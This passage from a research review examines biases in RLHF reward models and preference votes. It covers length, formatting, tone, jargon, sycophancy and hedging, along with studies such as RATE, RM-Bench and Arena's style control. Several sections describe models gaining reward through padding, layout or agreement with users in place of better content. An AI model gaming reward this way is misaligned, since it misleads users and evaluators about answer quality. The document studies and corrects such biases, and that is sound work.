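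Even after training on the pairs, the second reward model gave the rejected answer the higher score in 26% of them. Some of these disagreements may be due to raters' mistakes. Excluding pairs where GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference, its labels agreed with the raters in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked as the raters had, and in 34% of the pairs that both ranked the other way. GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, and Revel and colleagues read the pairs and found that the two answers were often indistinguishable.

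Revel and colleagues also had another model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. On these pairs, the reward model agreed with the raters 74% of the time before the rewording and 71% after. The odds that the reward model's ranking would reverse were about 12% higher when the rewording made the chosen answer less positive in tone, or the rejected answer more positive. Changes in eloquence had no detectable effect. This fits badly with an imprint of 0.81, although the sample was small and the labels, as noted, were unstable.

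### Length and layout in public votes

The largest collections of preferences come from websites where anyone can vote. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site ranks the AI models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each AI model a single strength score.

In August 2024 its operators, a research group called LMSYS, introduced a correction for form. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes it as extra terms in the same regression:

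$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(s_A-s_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ measures how much more of feature $k$ A's answer has than B's, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The features are the number of tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers and then normalises it. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40.

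Because each model has its own strength, the regression has to estimate the effect of length from variation around each model's habits, by testing whether a model does better against the same rival when its answer is relatively longer. The fact that wordy models win more isn't enough to estimate this effect. The estimate then determines how much of each model's success the correction removes.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the normalised features have a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. An answer with the same advantage in lists wins less than 51% of the time. When LMSYS did not control for length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Most of voters' apparent preference for lists is therefore associated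 with length, because answers with lists tend to be longer.

The correction moved some models a long way in the ranking:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained eight places when the ranking was corrected for layout and only two when it was corrected for length, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. How far a model moves also depends on how much the length and layout of its responses differ from those of its rivals, and on how close its score is to those of the models ranked near it.

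In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone and emojis, using an AI classifier to sort the answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask to be insulted. When the regression also included length and layout, however, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and the coefficient for emojis was practically zero. Presumably, very positive answers won so often in good part because the models that write cheerfully are also better in other ways.

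Voters on a second leaderboard also tended to prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which is unrelated to the *SEAL* study, covers votes people cast during ordinary chatbot conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Correcting for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth.

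In 2026, Arena still publishes its rankings for text, images, web search and documents both with and without the correction. The search ranking has used the uncorrected version by default since August 2025, because the operators noticed that form affected votes on search answers differently. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the regression gained two more terms in May 2026, when the site began to count votes from the middle of longer conversations. One corrects for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that models have when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena does not explain this advantage, but one possible cause is familiarity with a writing style.

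### How AI judges compare with people

Developers often use an AI judge because human votes are slow and expensive. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has a judge compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and reports how often the model wins. Early versions favoured long answers so strongly that developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction that resembles Arena's and came before it. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term for the model, one for the difficulty of the prompt and one for length. They then set the length difference to zero and calculate what the win rate would have been. The length term has the form

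$$\tanh\left(\frac{n_A-n_B}{\operatorname{sd}(n_A-n_B)}\right)$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the two answers and sd is the standard deviation. The function $\tanh$ flattens out at both ends, so once an answer is much longer than its rival, further length makes almost no difference. Unlike Arena's measure, this one treats 520 tokens against 500 exactly like 40 against 20.

Correcting AlpacaEval's ranking for length raised its correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet correct its own ranking for length, so that ranking still reflected any preference its voters had for longer answers. The closer match therefore suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had favoured length more than people did.

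People and AI judges can also both put form ahead of accuracy. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave crowd workers, experts and AI judges a set of answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Checking a fact takes knowledge or time, while anyone can see that an answer is short. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares AI judges' verdicts with more concrete tests of how well models behave and finds no correlation. A developer who uses such a judge to choose training methods could therefore raise a model's ratings from the judge without improving its results on those tests.

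AI judges and people can agree closely about rankings while often disagreeing about single answers, because errors cancel out over many comparisons. Preference optimisation learns from single answers, where people and judges still differ. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its visitors' votes that predicts human choices 8–10% more accurately than AI judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The votes must contain regularities that the judges miss or weigh differently. These could be matters of form, or equally, better signs of which answer is useful.

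Since July 2026, Arena has used this reward model to rank new models before enough people have voted, according to its *Product Changelog*. For models released after the reward model's training data ended in April, this ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. Arena also reports that people's preferences change over time, so a reward model needs fresh votes to stay accurate.

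### A preference for typical text

Researchers have to think of features like length, lists and tone in advance. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues propose a more general preference, which they call typicality bias. They suspect that raters favour text that seems familiar and easy to read, and they measure familiarity by the probability a base model gives the text.

HelpSteer is a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, those to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings.

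The solution of the RLHF objective shows what such a preference would do. Suppose the reward is the answer's true quality $q(x,y)$ plus a bonus for typicality, $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\big(q(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than one, and answers that were already common become more common. If two answers are equally good but one is twice as probable under the reference model, that answer becomes four times as probable as the other when α equals β, and 64 times as probable when α is five times β. Zhang and colleagues see this as one reason assistants give such similar answers when someone asks repeatedly for a joke or a story.

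The evidence is suggestive, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity. A clumsy or confusing answer is both improbable under a base model and less helpful, so some of the preference for typical text may be a preference for clarity. The claim also fits poorly with the results on vocabulary. Base hardly ever used "nuanced" or "underscore", so raters who simply preferred typical text should have disfavoured abstracts rich in such words. The two results are compatible, because an abstract can contain several unusual words and still be predictable as a whole, but they do suggest that raters' taste in form is more than one simple preference.

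### What votes can establish

Votes show quite reliably that longer answers win more often, but not that people like length itself. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right. The regression used to correct for length has no term for correctness, so it attributes some of that advantage to length and overcorrects, penalising the model for useful explanation. It can also undercorrect, because any appealing feature without its own term, such as vocabulary, still counts towards the model's strength.

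Scale AI's regression includes the time each answer took to load, and slower answers won more votes. The company suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but it also allows that something outside the regression could be responsible. The coefficient for length comes from the same kind of calculation, so it could also reflect something outside the regression, even though a preference for long answers is easier to believe in.

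An average over votes also depends on who voted and what they asked for. Scale AI's voters have a median age of 31, 89% have a university degree, and most of their prompts are everyday conversation. Raters in a company's training programme may have different tastes, and they often work from written instructions.

The reason behind a vote, however, is a limited guide to what training will do. Even if long answers win only because they contain more facts, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, as in the earlier example of lists and dates. Researchers cannot detect this mistake from votes alone and have to test the reward model on minimal pairs, in this case answers that differ only in length, to see whether the score changes.

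## Reward models tested with edited answers

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can edit one feature of an answer, score both versions and take the difference as the feature's effect on the score. In the answer about President Bush, for example, they could change "two terms" to "not one term but two" and see whether the contrast construction raises the score.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference in score is δ, the quantity that determines how far training spreads a feature. Detecting a slight preference in people takes thousands of choices, but a reward model always gives the same text the same score, so even one pair of answers reveals a small difference. Researchers still need many pairs, because the difference can vary from answer to answer. They also need edits that change only one thing, and making these is harder than collecting many pairs.

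### How a rewrite can mislead

Researchers usually have a language model do the editing, and it tends to make other changes as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They put spelling mistakes into reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. They then asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to make the misspelt reviews begin with a consonant and to change nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the spelling too. Finally, they asked it to rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. An open reward model called FsfairX gave one review these scores:

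| Version | Opening | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great" | Many mistakes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great to see" | Correct | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It was great" | Correct | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites shows no effect, which is surely right, since the spelling mistakes accounted for the two-point difference.

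RATE applies the same remedy to any feature. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ that has the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ a rewrite that lacks it. The estimated price for one answer is

$$\hat\delta=\begin{cases} r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature}\\[4pt] r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

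and the method averages this over many answers. The original never enters the comparison, so the rewriter's habits affect both sides and cancel out. This requires two assumptions. The rewriter must be equally likely to make an unintended change in either direction, and that change must be worth the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature. As Reber and colleagues added more spelling mistakes, the estimate from a single rewrite drifted away from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

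Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The simplest way to measure a preference for length is to compare the average scores of long and short answers in an existing dataset. RATE gave much smaller effects than this comparison, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing such averages.

But RATE's first assumption is doubtful for length. A rewriter has to add content to lengthen an answer, and it might not remove the same kind of content when it shortens one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the benefits of exercise. The short version is a plain sentence about the heart, muscles and stress. The long version specifies "at least 30 minutes daily", mentions the hormone cortisol, and hedges with "may". An estimate of the effect of length based on such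 pairs also includes the effects of extra facts, technical terms and caution.

### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrite to compare reward models with people on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers in which one version had more of the feature than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs.

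The reward models gave the longer version the higher score in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They favoured the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They favoured the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. They favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, in line with people's preferences, and the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. AI judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

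The preference for jargon may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, the answer with jargon was the chosen one in 54.4% of the cases where only one answer contained any. Some of those answers presumably won because their writers knew more. Jargon no longer indicates knowledge in the edited pairs, yet the reward models still favoured it nearly half the time. They seem to make the same error as in the earlier example of lists and dates, rewarding a visible feature in place of the quality that comes with it. However, the people who judged the edited pairs had not labelled the training data, and they may simply have disliked jargon more than those who had.

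The raters often disagreed about individual pairs. On average, the winning version got 72% of the votes for length and 74% for sycophancy. Random votes would give between 71% and 75%, depending on how often raters called a tie. The overall gap on length is too large to be chance, but a reward model that contradicts the majority on one pair is not necessarily wrong.

The result for vagueness has two further weaknesses. Three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves, because the questions were technical. In the pair they print as an example, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one consists of labelled topics such as "Data Utilization". Since these reward models strongly favour structure, layout may explain part of their apparent preference for vagueness.

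Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models on the edited pairs. Training on 500 such pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness cut the reward models' preference for the longer version from 60.1% to 45.2%, and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%. Separate corrections for lists and sycophancy seem to have overshot, because the models had not favoured those features more than people did. Disagreement with people rose by about four or five points on both features, although changes of that size could be due to chance.

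### Plain correct answers against polished wrong ones

Another way to test a reward model is to make form compete with accuracy. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. The correct answer says that it illustrates quantum superposition and scores 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score to 4.66. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply that raters would prefer the longer wrong answer to the correct one about 54% of the time.

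RM-Bench repeats this comparison across conversation, mathematics, programming and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer or, for safety prompts, a suitable and an unsuitable one. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every style of the better answer with every style of the worse one gives nine comparisons. The better answer has the richer style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the worse answer has the richer style in the Hard ones.

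The best reward model in 2024 got 89.0% of the Easy comparisons right, 74.7% of the Normal ones and 46.6% of the Hard ones. On Hard comparisons in mathematics it scored 28.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. SOLAR-10.7B, also in the top 20, did not have this bias and scored higher on Hard comparisons (69.4%) than on Easy ones (57.5%).

The Hard score reflects content as well as form. In the conversation section, short answers average 40 tokens and detailed ones 350 or more. A detailed wrong answer may contain one error among many true and useful statements that the short answer lacks. The comparisons between plain text and Markdown isolate form better, because GPT-4o was told to remove the formatting and leave the content unchanged.

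Newer reward models have improved, though unevenly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes models trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, instead reweighted the pairs in an existing dataset. They estimated how extra weight on each pair would affect RM-Bench performance, then retrained with weights chosen to raise the Hard score and lower the Easy one.

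| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Skywork V2, smallest | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2, best | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

In a simple model of the table's results, the better answer wins if $q+bd>0$, where $q$ is the part of the score gap that comes from content, $b$ is the bonus for the richer style, and $d$ is 1 in Easy comparisons, 0 in Normal ones and −1 in Hard ones. Reducing $b$ brings the Easy and Hard scores closer to the Normal score, which does not change. This is roughly what reweighting did. The retrained model relies less on style but is no better at recognising good content. The best Skywork model improved in all three groups, so it must also have become better at judging content.

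*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports the same trade-off in other existing correction methods, which consistently raised Hard scores and lowered Easy ones. Its own method, which intervenes on individual neurons, avoided the loss on Easy comparisons but slightly lowered one reward model's Hard score.

Having a reward model write out its reasons does not solve the problem either. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, studied models that list criteria, compare the answers on each one and then give a verdict. They argue that such a model can choose a winner by length or style and generate judgements to justify the choice afterwards. Rewarding only correct verdicts raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rewarding the individual judgements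 as well raised that accuracy to 63.4%, and also guiding the model towards good criteria during training raised it to 65.8%. The larger of their two models averages 75.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 96.0% for the best Skywork model.

### Biases that persist in recent reward models

A high score on RM-Bench does not rule out other biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from OpenAssistant.

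The test for length used school mathematics problems with three answers each. The correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and padded versions of the correct ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
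| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model favours padding so strongly that it appears to identify correct answers, but it does no better than chance when the lengths are similar. The newer models have the opposite bias, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers selected to remove the preference for long answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, did the padding in a single rewrite, which weakens the test. If it introduced mistakes or clumsy explanations, they would justify part of the penalty.

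The effect of length on a reward model's score depends on what the added text contains. The smallest Skywork model gives padded mathematics answers lower scores, yet on RM-Bench it still tends to score detailed answers higher than short ones.

All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. The researchers compared answers beginning "The answer is" with answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding the hedge to a correct answer reduced its chance of outscoring an incorrect one by 23 percentage points on average, so the bias affects content as well as tone. On mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks hedged wrong answers above confident wrong ones.

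The order of options in a question also affected the scores. The older model favoured the last option, while the newer ones favoured the first. All five reward models tended to reward agreement with the user. Even on questions they could answer correctly, they preferred the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

The last bias is towards the overall writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how probable 4,800 answers were under that model compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The average strength of the correlation across the ten language models was only about 0.1. The answers were unedited, so the reward models may partly have been responding to their quality.

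### What a probe can remove

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues look for it inside the reward model. Before its last layer produces a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf h$. The researchers average these lists over answers with a feature, such as padding, and over matching answers without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $\mathbf p$, which they call a probe. They then remove the part of $\mathbf h$ that lies along it:

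$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h-\alpha(\mathbf p^\top\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

The last layer scores $\mathbf h'$ instead. At $\alpha=1$ the correction removes that part entirely, and smaller values remove less.

The correction worked well on the padded answers, as the table shows, and nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging. But it can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether a reward model preferred high confidence when it had the question right. For the 8B Skywork model based on Qwen3, the full correction raised the correlation between preferring high confidence and being right from 0.18 to 0.39. For the one based on Llama, the full correction cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half the correction left it unchanged.

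The method fails on sycophancy because the reward model represents agreeing with a correct user and agreeing with a mistaken one in much the same way. On mathematics questions, the correction raised the Allen Institute model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. When the model was wrong and the user was right, its acceptance of the user's answer fell from 96% to 28%.

Results on new data are mixed even for length. Fein and colleagues applied the mathematics probe to RewardBench 2, a broader test. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the OpenAssistant model. It rose for the other four, though only the Allen Institute model's increase, from 0.37 to 0.44, was statistically significant. The researchers take these increases as evidence that the probe is undoing an excessive penalty on long answers. But these models already tended to give longer answers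 higher scores on this test, and the probe strengthened that tendency. The correlation alone doesn't show whether this is a problem, since longer answers may deserve higher scores.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length probe also worked better when the researchers built it from prompts like those they tested it on. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to AlpacaEval prompts, using a probe built from other AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

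### Finding features nobody thought to test

All these tests require researchers to think of a feature first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to suggest features instead. The model reads two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes features that might explain the gap. Another language model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Requiring both gives some protection against the rewriter's own habits. If it also corrects spelling, for instance, the higher score this brings would help a proposal pass the first test but make the second harder to pass. The researchers then used DPO to train the explainer to favour proposals that pass.

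On FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. More than half of the best explainer's proposals failed at least one test, so each proposal is only a hypothesis until tested.

From 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six habits that may raise scores without improving an answer:

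- padding the answer
- using more formal or polished words
- repeating details from the user's question
- mentioning related topics that the user did not ask about
- sounding more decisive
- adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty

Changing a single word can make an answer sound decisive, as when "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy". The example of precise uncertainty adds an invented confidence level of 80–90%, which nothing in the question supports, so it changes the answer's content as well as its form.

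He and colleagues then added these six habits to rejected answers and retrained the reward model on the new pairs. Its score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised the score to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the habits.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features inside a reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal numbers from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction and try to name what they share. He and colleagues cite two studies that use this method to find interpretable features in reward models, one of which focuses on safety. The dictionary may contain features that nobody would have listed in advance,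 but someone still has to interpret them, and a plausible name does not show that a feature affects the score.

Changing a feature and scoring the answer again tests whether that feature affects the score. SteerRM uses sparse autoencoders to reduce style bias in reward models without retraining them. Wang and colleagues report that, on one reward model, it raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons by 10.3 points, lowered it on Easy ones by 5.5 and left it almost unchanged on Normal ones. The features it targeted therefore accounted for some of the model's preference for style.

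### From a price to a change in behaviour

A score difference shows that a reward model gives an assistant an incentive to use a feature, but not that the assistant learned to use it more during training. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity carries over to the assistant trained with it.

As the solution of the RLHF objective showed, the effect of rewarding or penalising a feature depends on the KL penalty, on how often the reference model already uses the feature and on whether the best answers have it. The reward or penalty may also differ between edited test answers and those the assistant writes during training. Similarly, the newer reward models penalised padding in mathematics but gave longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2.

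Liu and colleagues provide limited evidence that the incentive matters. They compared four assistants, each trained with a different reward model. The more accurate the reward model was on Hard conversation comparisons, the less the assistant depended on length and Markdown for its ratings. But there were only four assistants, and their reward models had learned from different datasets, so the reward models may have differed in other ways too. A firmer test would train the same model against reward models that differ only in the bias. Most of the reward models in these studies are also open, and they may reward form differently from the private reward models behind commercial assistants.

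## Training experiments on length and formatting

Researchers can test whether a reward changes how a model writes by altering the reward or the preference data, retraining the model and comparing the results. Most of these experiments concern length, which is easy to measure.

### How much of the reward came from length

Researchers noticed early on that models write longer answers after RLHF, but mostly dismissed this as a quirk of the training algorithm. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined the effect in three settings with different sources of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the pairs came from users' votes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the one it was instructed to make unhelpful counted as rejected.

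Training in each setting started from an SFT version of Meta's Llama 7B and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rise in average reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the rise at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

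For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide, compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each bin, and averaged the differences over the bins. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain in reward showed up within the bins. Most of it would have if the model had learned to write better answers of the same length.

The 2% figure is unreliable because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped on WebGPT, leaving few bins to compare. The researchers repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. The figure for Stack may be high because answers there were already close to the maximum length before RLHF, so the model could gain little by writing more.

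### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{n}{L}-1\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $L$ is a target length, set at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Regardless of quality, a 100-token answer on WebGPT scores 0.64 and a 156-token answer scores 1.

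A panel of AI judges compared the resulting answers with those of the SFT model. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
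| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. Training for length must have done more than make the answers longer. The last row shows that, on WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers were longer than those of the model trained on the formula, but the judges preferred them only about half the time.

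Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. A model can lengthen an answer by repeating itself, but repetition is improbable under the SFT model and so incurs a large penalty. Describing things more fully incurs a smaller one. The third row fits this explanation, since without the penalty the answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew even longer and lost most of their advantage. The improvement over the SFT model may well have been real, but the experiment casts doubt on how much the reward models contributed to it beyond encouraging longer answers.

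### Countermeasures and their uneven results

The same study tested several ways to stop answers from growing longer during PPO: strengthening the KL penalty, leaving very long answers out of the updates, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, and rescaling the reward. Most of these changes made answers shorter than ordinary RLHF did, but none made them as short as before training. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and leaving out long answers worked only on WebGPT. In the other settings, the reward stopped rising and training often failed. The models that trained successfully won between 41% and 49% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF.

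Changing the preference data looked more promising. The longer answer was chosen in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. These imbalances are modest, but the reward models strongly favoured longer answers. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, this cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length was still 0.62. The balancing worked as hoped only on Stack, where the correlation disappeared. The assistant trained with the new Stack reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model, and beat ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons.

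Another method added pairs in which an answer to the question asked was preferred to an answer to a different question. It weakened the correlation in all three settings without lowering accuracy. The assistants trained this way won 58% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF on Stack, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

To see why the bias persisted, the researchers tracked how confidently each reward model ranked its training pairs. Each model scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. When it scored one clearly higher, it usually favoured the longer answer, even when the raters had chosen the shorter one. Length may dominate because it is one of the few patterns a model can easily learn from noisy judgements.

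In the same study, DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, so PPO can't be the only cause. The scores of a reward model trained on harmlessness judgements fell slightly with length, and PPO with that reward model did not make answers longer. Whether RLHF lengthens text therefore depends on the preferences used in training. For harmlessness, the preferred answer is often a refusal, which is short.

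### Correcting the objective

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much DPO can amplify a small difference in length. In Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Its answers were longest when β was smallest, as the theory predicts.

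Their correction subtracts $\alpha$ points of reward for every token. Carrying this through the derivation of DPO gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\alpha\big(n_w-n_l\big)\right)\right]$$

where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. It may seem odd that a penalty on length adds a positive term when the chosen answer is longer. The term acts as an explanation that the loss has already accepted. If length accounts for part of the verdict, the model has less left to learn from it.

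Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 120, with $\alpha=0.01$, a value that Park and colleagues used for the Anthropic data. The extra term is then 0.8. Both log-ratios are zero at the start of training, so the loss gives the longer answer a 69% chance of winning. The strength of the update is proportional to the probability that the loss gives the rejected answer, which is 31% here and 50% in ordinary DPO. If the shorter answer had been chosen, that probability would be 69%, and the update would be more than twice as strong.

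At the same KL penalty strength (β), the length correction shortened answers considerably and had no significant effect on how often GPT-4 preferred them to the chosen answers in the data. Park and colleagues also compared runs that produced answers of about the same length. A strong KL penalty can make ordinary DPO produce short answers, but it also limits everything else the model learns. Corrected runs with a weaker penalty produced equally short answers, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than those of ordinary DPO.

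*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO calculates an answer's likelihood, because summing log-probabilities makes the method sensitive to length. It reports better performance with outputs 10–40% shorter.

### Correcting the reward model

RLHF with a separate reward model allows a different approach, in which one part of the reward model learns about length and is then discarded. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version that trains a large reward model and a much smaller one together on the same preference pairs. The small model receives noisy input, so it can learn little except crude patterns such as length. Training then pushes the large model less towards those patterns, and only the large model supplies the reward during PPO.

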